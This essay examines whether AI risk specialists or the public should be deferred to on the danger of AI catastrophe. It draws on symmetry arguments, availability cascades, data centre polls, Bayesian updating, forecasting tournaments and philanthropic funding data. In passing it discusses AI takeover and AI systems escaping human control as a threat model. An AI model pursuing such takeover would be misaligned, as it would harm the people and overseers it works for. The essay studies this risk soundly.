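### The symmetry principle

Under the symmetry principle, a person who dismisses a public fear because experts consider the hazard small should accept the same experts' judgment when they say the public fears something too little. Anyone who used the 1987 report to attack spending on waste sites, while ignoring its ratings of radon and global warming, would have violated this principle by accepting the staff's judgment only when it was convenient.

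The principle also applies to people who side with the public. A critic who says that AI catastrophe deserves little attention because voters rank it low should also defer to voters when they rank hazardous waste high. A critic who defers only on AI is really relying on their own opinion about the hazards, and should defend that opinion directly.

Symmetry applies to beliefs about how large a danger is. It does not require equal spending on equal dangers, because one may be much cheaper to reduce, as Alm pointed out. It also allows experts to have more authority on one hazard than on another, as long as the reason is not the direction of their disagreement with the public. People might offer four differences as reasons to treat alarm and reassurance differently.

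If a neglected danger does permanent damage, waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The Science Advisory Board compared action on such dangers to an insurance premium, worth paying even when the data are incomplete. It thought action was especially justified if it brought other benefits, as saving energy would have done even if the climate had turned out to be stable.

Irreversibility is a good reason to act on weaker evidence, and most forms of AI catastrophe would be irreversible. But the same reason applies to any irreversible hazard, no matter who is worried about it. If the public feared that a new technology would do permanent damage and experts thought it safe, the experts would need unusually strong evidence before telling people to relax. AI risk specialists who appeal to irreversibility have to extend the same caution to fears they do not share.

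Calming a fear can burden people too, which weakens the case for holding alarms to a higher standard of proof. Alarms tend to bring taxes, rules and delays, but calming a fear lifts these burdens only from the people who were paying for protection. If an agency stops cleaning up a waste site because the risk is small, taxpayers save money, but the neighbours are left with the waste without having agreed to it. The alarm about radon, by contrast, could work largely by persuading homeowners to test their own houses.

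A decision should require stronger evidence the more it burdens people who have not accepted it, and leaving them exposed to a risk counts as a burden. This makes some responses to AI risk much easier to justify than others. Funding research costs each taxpayer very little, whereas halting AI development would deprive many people of benefits they want.

Deaths from car accidents are recorded, so nobody has to rely on expert intuition to know how many there are. There is no such record for AI takeover, and this is the most serious obstacle for specialists who claim the same authority as the EPA's scientists.

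A count of past deaths isn't essential, though. In Hammitt's survey, 93% of respondents put asteroid and comet impacts in the bottom group. He thought this neglect might be a mistake, citing an estimate that an object at least 2 km across hits the Earth about once in a million years. Over a 70-year life, that gives a chance of 70 in a million, which is 70 times the limit regulators often apply to chemicals. Astronomers have no human deaths to count, but they can defend such a figure because other scientists can check the methods behind it. The survey also shows that general expertise in risk doesn't guarantee good judgement about an unfamiliar catastrophe.

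Even estimates based on measurement can be badly wrong. In 1991 a NASA study found that the ozone layer over the United States had thinned by almost 5% since 1978, nearly twice as much as scientists had thought months earlier. The EPA raised its forecast of extra skin cancer deaths over 50 years to 200,000, 21 times its previous figure. AI risk specialists have neither a record of past AI takeovers nor a model that most of them accept, so their errors could easily be larger.

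The public therefore owes experts' estimates of AI risk less deference than it owes an estimate of deaths from air pollution. This doesn't make the danger smaller, and it weakens confident reassurance just as much, since an expert who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million has no track record to rely on either. Jonathan Lash, who co-chaired the 1990 study, wrote that Chicken Little "has occasionally been right" and has sometimes been wrong too.

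Experts can gain from alarm or from reassurance. One of the nine members of the subcommittee that rated oil spills low worked for Atlantic Richfield, an oil company. That is a reason to examine the rating more closely, but most of the other members were university scientists, and outsiders could check the reason they gave, that ecosystems usually recover from spills.

People who study AI catastrophe for a living would lose funding and standing if the danger turned out to be tiny. Companies that build AI benefit when reassurance keeps regulators away, although they may also benefit when alarm makes their products sound powerful. Neither side can dismiss the other by pointing to its financial interests. It makes sense to give more weight to people whose income doesn't depend on the answer, although few of them may know AI well.

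Each of these differences depends on facts about a particular hazard or group of experts, so none of them justifies a general rule that experts may calm the public but not alarm it, or the reverse.

### Fear and calm can spread in the same way

One argument for overruling public fear is that it often grows without new evidence. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, first published in 1999, Kuran and Sunstein (2007) described how this happens through what they called an availability cascade. After an event such as a chemical leak, the availability heuristic makes the danger seem more likely. People talk about it, which makes it come to mind more easily for others, who then talk about it too.

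Two processes drive an availability cascade. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt what others seem to believe. In a reputational cascade, people say what will win approval, even if they privately disagree. Kuran and Sunstein called people who try to start cascades to advance their own agendas "availability entrepreneurs", and found them in companies, government and the media as well as in campaign groups.

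An informational cascade can go wrong even when everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose a chemical is dangerous, and each resident of a town has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. They state their opinions one after another. If the first two have misleading clues, both say the chemical is safe. Even if the third resident's clue suggests danger, two opinions outweigh one clue, so she also says it is safe, and so does everyone after her. The chance that the first two clues are both misleading is 9% (0.3 × 0.3), even though all the residents' clues combined would almost certainly have given the right answer. If the chemical were harmless, a false scare would be equally likely to start this way.

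Kuran and Sunstein's main examples were scares, including the one at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. They thought such errors could last indefinitely. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has similarly argued that lasting public fear of terrorism has driven excessive spending since 2001, and that officials have followed this fear more than they created it.

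But the theory explains misplaced calm equally well. Kuran and Sunstein noted that social pressure can remove dissenting views from public discussion, and that campaigns sometimes do good by overcoming "public torpor". Someone who privately worries that AI could end humanity may say nothing for fear of looking silly, as Elsey and Moss suspected of their British respondents. Others then hear nobody mention the danger and conclude there isn't much to worry about.

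Cascades can also form in small groups, including groups of activists with a common aim. AI risk specialists read one another's work and often share colleagues and funders, so agreement among a hundred of them may reflect far fewer than a hundred independent judgements.

Kuran and Sunstein proposed insulating civil servants from mass demands for new regulation. This would help against a false scare but not with a danger the public neglects, because then nobody is demanding regulation. They also proposed a public database of scientific information on risks, which would help in both cases.

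It is also easy to call a fear a cascade before showing that it is wrong. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sunstein dismissed many alleged risks as the product of mass delusion in his later book *Risk and Reason*, and wrote that nobody had proved that Love Canal's contamination posed significant risks to anyone. Nobody has proved that AI will escape human control either, so a specialist who accepts lack of proof as grounds for dismissing fears about Love Canal can hardly complain when a sceptic dismisses fears about AI on the same grounds.

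### Data centres as a test

The public worries more than specialists do about some of AI's effects. Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. AI risk specialists rarely put these effects first. In *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, Kennedy (2026) compared two Pew Research Center surveys and found that many Americans worry about them and that the number is growing.

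| Share of US adults who call data centres mostly bad for | January 2026 | July–August 2026 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Tax revenue in the area | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reported that in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a lower figure for data centres in November, though differences in wording and sample could explain the gap.

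When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Few of the reasons concerned AI itself. In a poll reported by Issues & Insights (2026), 37% said higher electricity costs would worry them most about a nearby data centre, and 21% said demand on the grid. About three-quarters of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike were concerned.

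The turn against data centres could be a cascade. Opinion soured a lot in about six months, even on jobs and tax revenue, where Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* had found more people expecting good than harm in January. Opinion declined on all five questions at once, which looks more like a change in general attitude than like people learning five separate things. In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported that few people claimed to know a lot about data centres. But companies were also building more of them during those months, and people may have been reacting to what they saw or paid.

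Data centres look unlikely to cause a national water crisis in the US, but one could still strain the water supply of a dry county. US data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 50 gallons per American. By 2030 AI could need as much water as 6 to 10 million Americans use at home, or only 2 to 3% of the country's household use.

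Electricity is a bigger burden. Data centres' share of US electricity consumption rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4%, and Fortune reported that it could reach 12% by 2028. Growth that fast requires new power stations and transmission lines, and HotHardware, a technology news site, reported that other customers sometimes pay for grid upgrades. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reported that residents at Lake Tahoe do not know who will supply their power from May 2027, because their current supplier has decided to serve data centres instead.

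Such reports show that the harm is possible and has probably occurred in some places. They don't measure how much data centres have added to a typical bill, which fuel prices and old equipment also push up. Still, the public worries most about power, where the national figures are also most striking. People who live near data centres probably know more about the noise and traffic than any AI specialist.

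AI risk specialists therefore have no good grounds for calling these fears foolish. They can consistently say that AI catastrophe would be far worse, because ranking one danger above another doesn't require denying the second. They also lack the special authority on the subject that energy economists and hydrologists have.

### A rule for both directions

A fair rule would let experts overrule the public only if their conclusion still holds after allowing for their own possible errors. Let *p* be the experts' estimate of a danger and *k* the largest factor by which informed critics think it could plausibly be wrong. Experts may raise a hazard above its public ranking if *p* / *k* is still high enough to justify the move, and lower it if *p* × *k* is still low enough. The critics should include people with no stake in the answer, and they should demand a larger *k* when the decision would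 put heavy burdens on people who have not accepted them.

Ord allowed for a factor of 3 either way in his estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. Critics might reasonably use a factor of 100, given how little there is to check the estimate against. Dividing by 100 gives 1 in 1,000, or 8 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone now alive. A risk that large still deserves far more attention than voters give it, provided spending would remove a good part of it. But it no longer ranks above pandemics, which Ord put at 1 in 30. The rule therefore supports specialists who want AI catastrophe to have a much higher priority than it has now, but gives much less support to those who insist it must come first. Critics who consider takeover nearly impossible would choose a still larger *k*, and specialists would have to answer their arguments instead of excluding them from the panel.

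Under the rule, experts can say that data centres are not draining the country's water, since the total would be 150 gallons per person a year even if the estimate for 2023 were three times too low. But nobody can promise a particular town that its bills will not rise, because that needs local measurements and a margin for error.

AI risk specialists who accept the rule would have to publish the range their critics consider plausible alongside their own. They would have to let people who study power and water assess data centres, and accept the findings even if they supported the protesters. They also could not treat polls as wisdom only when the results suit them. A specialist who cites the 71% who oppose local data centres as proof of the public's good sense has to explain why the same public's low ranking of AI catastrophe should count for less.

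## Should specialists lower their estimates because the public ranks AI low?

Suppose a specialist puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% and then learns that most people rank it well below war and climate change as a danger. Disagreement is often a good reason to revise a belief, but the public's ranking should change the specialist's estimate only if people would have ranked AI differently had the danger been larger.

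### When another person's opinion should count

Philosophers have mostly approached disagreement through simple cases. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagined two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. They have done this for years and have been right equally often when they disagreed, and neither is tired or has drunk more than usual. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. He draws a similar lesson from a case in which two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data, and one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%.

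*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal-weight view, that people should give an epistemic peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. Two people are peers, roughly, if each would expect the other to be just as likely to be right if they disagreed. Suppose two friends who are peers judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the official results, and one of them is 70% confident of being right each time they disagree. After enough races, he would be almost certain that he was the better judge, with no evidence except that his friend kept disagreeing with him, a result Elga considered absurd.

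According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), Thomas Kelly objected to the view, arguing that two people who both misread their evidence do not become reasonable by averaging their confidence levels. In his example, the evidence supports a confidence of 30%, but the two people start at 70% and 90% and settle on 80%.

The dispute matters little for the public ranking, because few members of the public are the specialists' peers on this question. The encyclopedia lists ability, evidence, background knowledge, time, attention and freedom from bias among the things that put someone in a good position to judge. Specialists have spent years on the subject, while a survey respondent may spend a few seconds on it. The public might be less biased, since few people's jobs depend on the answer, but that is unlikely to make up for their disadvantages on the other factors.

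Christensen has proposed a principle he calls "Minimal Humility": someone who has thought casually about a question for ten minutes should give up their answer on learning that 1,000 people, most of them smarter and better informed, have independently and unanimously reached the opposite one. This principle does not require the public to adopt the specialists' view of AI risk, because the specialists disagree with one another about the probabilities and often work from the same few arguments.

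### How far a low ranking should move an estimate

Even the opinion of someone who is less likely to be right can be evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence calls for. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is the probability that the public would rank AI low if a catastrophe were coming, divided by the probability that it would do so if none were. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. If the specialist thinks a low ranking is twice as likely when no catastrophe is coming, the ratio is 1/2, so the odds fall to 1 to 18 and the estimate to about 5%. If the specialist thinks a low ranking is only 1.1 times as likely when no catastrophe is coming, the odds fall to 1 to 9.9 and the estimate to about 9%.

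Readers can choose between these figures by considering what a high ranking would have meant. If a low ranking is evidence against the danger, a high ranking must be evidence for it. The table is based on an assumed 90% chance that the public would rank AI low if no catastrophe were coming.

| How many times as likely a low ranking is if no catastrophe is coming | 10% becomes, after a low ranking | 10% becomes, after a high ranking |
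|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 38% |

On that assumption, a specialist who halves their estimate because of a low ranking would have had to nearly quadruple it if the polls had come out the other way. Hardly anyone who studies AI catastrophe would nearly quadruple an estimate because of a poll, and a specialist who wouldn't should not halve it because of one either. Likewise, critics who cite low rankings as strong evidence should be much more worried after Public First's 2026 poll, in which AI ranked high, than they were before it.

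A low ranking is very weak evidence about the danger of AI if people have not considered the question, since they would then leave AI off their lists however dangerous it was. The British surveys on extinction suggest that many had not considered it. A low ranking is probably still slightly more likely if the danger is small than if it is large, because a large danger might have produced more warning signs for the public to notice by now.

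A ranking also has to measure what people think will happen, and The Argument's poll showed that questions about top issues mostly do not. Taken at face value, the median estimate of 15% that Rethink Priorities found among Americans should push the specialist's estimate up. If that figure deserves little weight because people gave it without much thought, the ranking deserves little weight for the same reason.

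The ratio also depends on whether people formed their views independently. Suppose each person's low ranking of AI divides the specialist's odds by only 1.1. Ten independent rankings would together divide the odds by about 2.6 (1.1^10), lowering the specialist's estimate from 10% to about 4%. A hundred would lower it to about 1 in 124,000. Millions of people rank AI low, so if their views were independent and each was even slightly informative, the estimate would fall almost to zero.

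The public's rankings are not independent of one another, and Goldman (2001) explains why this matters in *Experts*. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Anyone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from the followers, no matter how many there are. The same holds for followers who copy the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as they are just as likely to copy a false belief as a true one. A second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to share the first person's belief when it is true than when it is false.

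Most people learn about AI from the news, films and one another, so a million low rankings may contain little more information than the coverage behind them. That coverage could be right, but a specialist can examine it directly. *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) makes a similar point about deferring to two experts. Even a Bayesian who treats their opinions as evidence cannot tell how far to update without a view about how those opinions are related.

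For these reasons, 9% is more reasonable than 5%. The 1.1 is a judgement rather than a measurement, but a much larger figure would be justified only if the public had considered the question, answered it separately and been asked about likelihood.

### Common sense as a starting point

A better argument for deference relies on a smaller group than the public. In *Common sense as a prior*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead recommended believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. The coalition should consist of people whom many others would recognise as trustworthy, for example because of their success in science or business. Impressing the person deferring isn't enough, because people tend to be impressed by those who share their strengths, and therefore also their blind spots.

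Unlike following majority opinion, Beckstead's rule gives extra weight to people with good judgement, and it allows a specialist to disagree with all of them if they would change their minds on seeing the specialist's evidence. A specialist can test this by trying to convince them, but winning the argument isn't enough. Beckstead imagined the world's smartest creationist debating an ordinary high school student who believes in evolution. The student would lose badly but should hardly change his mind, because he knows that plenty of people could beat him on either side.

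AI risk specialists have had some success with this test. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, noted that 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement in a July 2023 poll, but in 2024 only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

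Beckstead's rough guide was to use the opinions of the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-level education. The Harvard result suggests that some highly educated people were harder to convince than the general public. But the students all came from one campus, and the sentence is about priority rather than probability. People can also sign a statement without believing the probability is as high as 10%.

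Beckstead thought his approach was weakest where people won't consider the arguments carefully. He also expected people to try harder to be accurate when mistakes would soon hurt them, as in their own jobs, than on politics, religion and philosophy. For most people, AI catastrophe is more like the second group. A business leader's good investment record is therefore weaker evidence of good judgment about AI takeover than it first appears, and the views of people who have studied the question and disagree are more useful.

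### Disagreement among people who know the arguments

Under the principle for groups in Christensen's *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (2014), people should become less confident to the extent that they have strong reason, independent of the dispute, to think their opponents are well informed and likely to have reasoned correctly. A specialist has no such reason to think this of the average survey respondent, but does have one for an AI researcher who has read the same papers and thinks takeover very unlikely. When two friends disagree, one can sometimes suppose the other is drunk or joking, but nobody can plausibly suppose that of hundreds of researchers at once.

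Specialists might answer that such critics are not really their peers. Elga made this argument about messy disputes. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and Ann has already concluded that Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion either, so the equal-weight view lets her keep her opinion. Similarly, a specialist may think a critic is wrong about how fast AI is improving and whether AI systems will develop goals of their own.

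The critic can discount the specialist in the same way, so Elga's answer doesn't resolve their disagreement. Questions they disagreed about in the past, and that events have since settled, would be more informative. Goldman discussed five kinds of evidence that an outsider can use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. He thought track records might be the best of these, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can assess today. For example, almost nobody can work out when an eclipse will darken a particular town in the next century, but anyone in the town can check the prediction on the day.

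The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a partial track record. Domain experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, debated the chance of various catastrophes this century. The experts' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3%, while the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

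Participants also forecast AI progress. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025, much sooner than either group had expected. Kestin and Soares noted that this was also more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021.

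On this question, the experts gave the actual outcome almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This result weakens the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction if they based it on slow AI progress. But someone can underestimate how well AI will do mathematics and still be right that it will not kill everyone, and no contest has yet settled a question about extinction.

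Newer surveys show the same wide spread. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, but a minority with high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%.

These figures give a specialist at 10% a stronger reason to reconsider than the public ranking does. Averaging that estimate with the typical AI researcher's gives 7.5%, and averaging it with the typical superforecaster's gives about 5%. The second figure is probably too low, because AI catastrophe includes outcomes short of extinction, which the superforecasters were not estimating. The specialist would also have to decide how much weight to give the superforecasters, given that they misjudged AI progress. By the same reasoning, researchers who put the risk at 1% have as much reason to raise their estimates.

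*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent expert panel. It used a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI over the next five years. For 18 of them, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% if companies and governments took no further measures. The estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

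These percentages are much higher than earlier ones, partly because the study set a lower bar for catastrophe. It counted any outcome that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. AI could cause a $100 billion loss without coming close to what is usually meant by an AI catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues noted that earlier forecasting tournaments, which asked about events such as the deaths of 800 million people, produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

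The experts did not agree on which risk should come first. Each chose three top concerns, and no risk was chosen by much more than a quarter of the experts.

| Risk | Share of experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

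If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, and even the top risk received only about twice that. It is therefore hard to identify a single expert ranking that conflicts with the public's. Several of the leading concerns could lead to AI catastrophe, but disinformation is also among the public's main worries about AI.

The experts' concerns also differed from their estimates of severity. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity. The study suggests that some experts were responding to salience or considering something the severity scale missed. Both explanations are familiar from surveys of the public.

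### Who becomes a specialist

Specialists' estimates may be high partly because of who chooses to join the field. Suppose 100 equally able people study the arguments for AI catastrophe, and 20 conclude that the chance is at least 10% while 80 conclude that it is below 1%. If ten people from the first group and two from the second take jobs in AI risk, a survey of the field would show 83% putting the chance at 10% or more, although only 20% of everyone who studied the arguments did.

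The ten people's agreement in this example is much weaker evidence than it looks, because most people who were not convinced did something else instead. This is true even though no one has lied or reasoned badly, and the ten may be right. The essay *Ingroup deference* discusses this problem for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI. If the movement's beliefs on a question were unusual from the start, members have reason to move towards the beliefs of outsiders.

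The Delphi study probably has some of this bias. Of the 826 experts invited through a database and referrals, 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Most questions went only to experts in the risk concerned, who might be especially worried about it. The study acknowledges that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than experts in general.

Selection can also lower estimates among AI researchers. Someone who expects AI to end in disaster may refuse to help build it, so the people who do build it would be less worried than those who considered the job and turned it down. Kestin and Soares mention career choice as a possible reason for researchers' low estimates. The best people to ask would therefore be those who studied the arguments before they had a stake in the answer, including those who left the subject.

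### What specialists can say in reply

Specialists could reply that they have already taken into account whatever the public knows. The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* argues that someone who fully knows the arguments for a claim has little left to learn from an authority's opinion of it. If the public ranks AI low because no AI disaster has happened so far, specialists know that too, and lowering their estimates again because of the ranking would count the same evidence twice.

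This reply works well against the public ranking but is weak against informed critics. The case for AI takeover is a series of judgements about how AI systems acquire goals, whether developers would notice bad ones and whether anybody could intervene in time. A specialist can know every step and still misjudge one. Mathematicians ask colleagues to check their proofs for the same reason. When a critic who knows the same steps reaches a much lower estimate, that suggests one of them has made a mistake, and the specialist can't assume it was the critic.

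### What would justify a larger change

A low estimate from the public would be much stronger evidence if people still gave it after hearing balanced information. The right test would be to ask a random sample of people for the probability of AI catastrophe, give them the best arguments from both sides, let them question specialists and critics, and then ask them again in private. Using separate groups with different speakers would show whether the result depended on one persuasive person. If people understood the case for AI catastrophe and still thought catastrophe very unlikely, specialists could no longer say that the public had not thought about it.

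Siegrist and colleagues found that lay rankings of food hazards were stable in this way, but that is weak evidence that rankings of a risk as unfamiliar as AI catastrophe would be too.

The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026 gives a first indication. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match.

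| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, which fits the specialists' claim that people give AI little thought until someone explains the danger. People who already knew the arguments moved less, as one would expect if they heard little that was new. Only two people in the expert row changed their answers, so it shows no clear trend.

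The event was not a fair test of public opinion. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are not typical, and their median estimate was already around 50% when they arrived. The main speaker argued for one side and co-wrote the study, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with him. A good speaker could probably also have moved newcomers towards a false conclusion. A rise in estimates after such a talk is therefore weak evidence that the danger is real, though it suggests that a low ranking among people who have never heard the case may not last.

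A balanced study with a random sample could change specialists' estimates much more. Suppose participants still put the chance of catastrophe near 1% after hearing both sides, and a specialist who puts it at 10% thinks this result is five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The specialist's odds would go from 1 to 9 to 1 to 45, which lowers the estimate to about 2%. If participants instead moved up towards 10% and stayed there for months, critics who put the chance far below that would have to explain why.

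## Is low public concern a reason to give AI catastrophe more attention?

A specialist who still puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% despite the polls has to decide how much money and effort it deserves. Critics take the low public ranking as a reason to spend less, but many donors draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if few people worry about AI catastrophe, few are working to prevent it, so an extra researcher or dollar achieves more there than on a danger that already has plenty of both.

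### How neglect enters the calculation

The donors' argument relies on the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, a method for comparing problems as different as malaria and nuclear war. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker, created it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a charity that gives career advice, defines the three factors as quantities:

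- Importance is the good that solving 1% of the problem would do.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar, or one more worker, would increase the resources.

When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

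Money already spent matters because people tend to fund the best opportunities first, so later donations tend to achieve less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources solves about the same further share of the problem. In *Part 4* of a series on the subject, Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicted this pattern for fields such as research and lobbying, where problems are one-off and unlike one another.

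Suppose that each doubling of spending on a problem solves another 1% of it. If the problem now gets $100 million a year, an extra $1 million raises spending by 1% and solves about 0.014% of the problem. If it gets $1 billion a year, the same $1 million raises spending by only 0.1% and solves about 0.0014%. An extra dollar therefore does no more good on a problem that is ten times as important but already has ten times the funding.

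Public concern is not part of the formula, so it matters only if it affects how much money and labour a problem gets, or how much that money and labour can achieve.

### What each danger receives

For each danger, the table shows the share of British adults who named it as a likely cause of extinction (survey by Rethink Priorities, 2024) and how much philanthropists spend on reducing it.

| Danger | Share who named it | Philanthropic spending | Period |
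|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | $11.7–18.4 billion | 2024 |
| Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | 42% | $27 million (nuclear only) | 2021 |
| Pandemics | 37% | Over $150 million (Coefficient Giving only) | 2026, to September |
| AI | 9% | About $1.85 billion | 2026, expected |

The climate figure comes from ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) and covers only efforts to limit climate change. In the Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*, Mountford said that early data suggested funding had held steady or risen in 2025. The nuclear figure comes from an index of peace and security grants and is the latest one listed in the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*.

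The AI total is the sum of the estimates for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It counts some money twice because funders give to one another, and more than half of it comes from Coefficient Giving. The total from the same list for 2025 is about $570 million, so spending has roughly tripled in a year. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

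So philanthropists have funded work on AI despite low public concern about it, while nuclear risk has drawn little of their money even though public concern is high. A consortium of nuclear funders received nearly 500 applications to its first open call and gave 12 projects a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the grants covered about 8% of that amount.

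Ord rated the existential risk from AI 100 times as high as the risk from nuclear war, but AI now gets about 68 times as much philanthropic money as nuclear risk got in 2021. If doubling the money would remove the same share of either risk, the next dollar does only about 1.5 times as much good on AI. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a comparison only when the difference is at least a hundredfold, so by that standard this difference is too small to favour either cause with confidence. The next dollar would do more good on nuclear risk if nuclear funding has halved since 2021, or if the donor also counts wars that humanity would recover from, which Ord's estimate leaves out. On the same assumptions, the next dollar would do 600 to 1,000 times as much good on AI as on climate change.

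Philanthropy is only part of the spending that bears on these risks. Nine governments spent $119 billion on their nuclear arsenals in 2025, according to *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion* by ICAN, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. People who believe in deterrence would count some of that as preventing war, while ICAN considers the weapons themselves the danger. Ordinary health spending indirectly helps prevent pandemics by paying for laboratories and vaccines. 80,000 Hours leaves such indirect effort out of its measure of neglectedness and accounts for it under tractability, reasoning that others will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

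Governments and companies also spend money on AI safety, but the known sums are modest. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for instance, pools over £27 million, some of it from AI companies. Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compared the investment in them to "a rounding error" next to the money for more powerful systems.

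*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) includes an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. That is 200 times what philanthropists expect to spend on AI safety this year, even though it counts only the part of the companies' value that their owners might give away. Funding for preventing AI catastrophe is therefore tiny compared with the industry that could cause it, though it is no longer low by the standards of philanthropy.

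### Why markets and elections neglect rare disasters

A danger may be real even if nobody is paid to prevent it. Markets often respond to growing problems. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, pointed out that when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it or find substitutes. But a sudden catastrophe may come without such a signal, leaving markets and governments no chance to adjust.

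Liability doesn't give companies enough reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $100 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most 1% of the cost, and if humanity went extinct, no court would be left to make them pay anything. A company that makes its systems safer also pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

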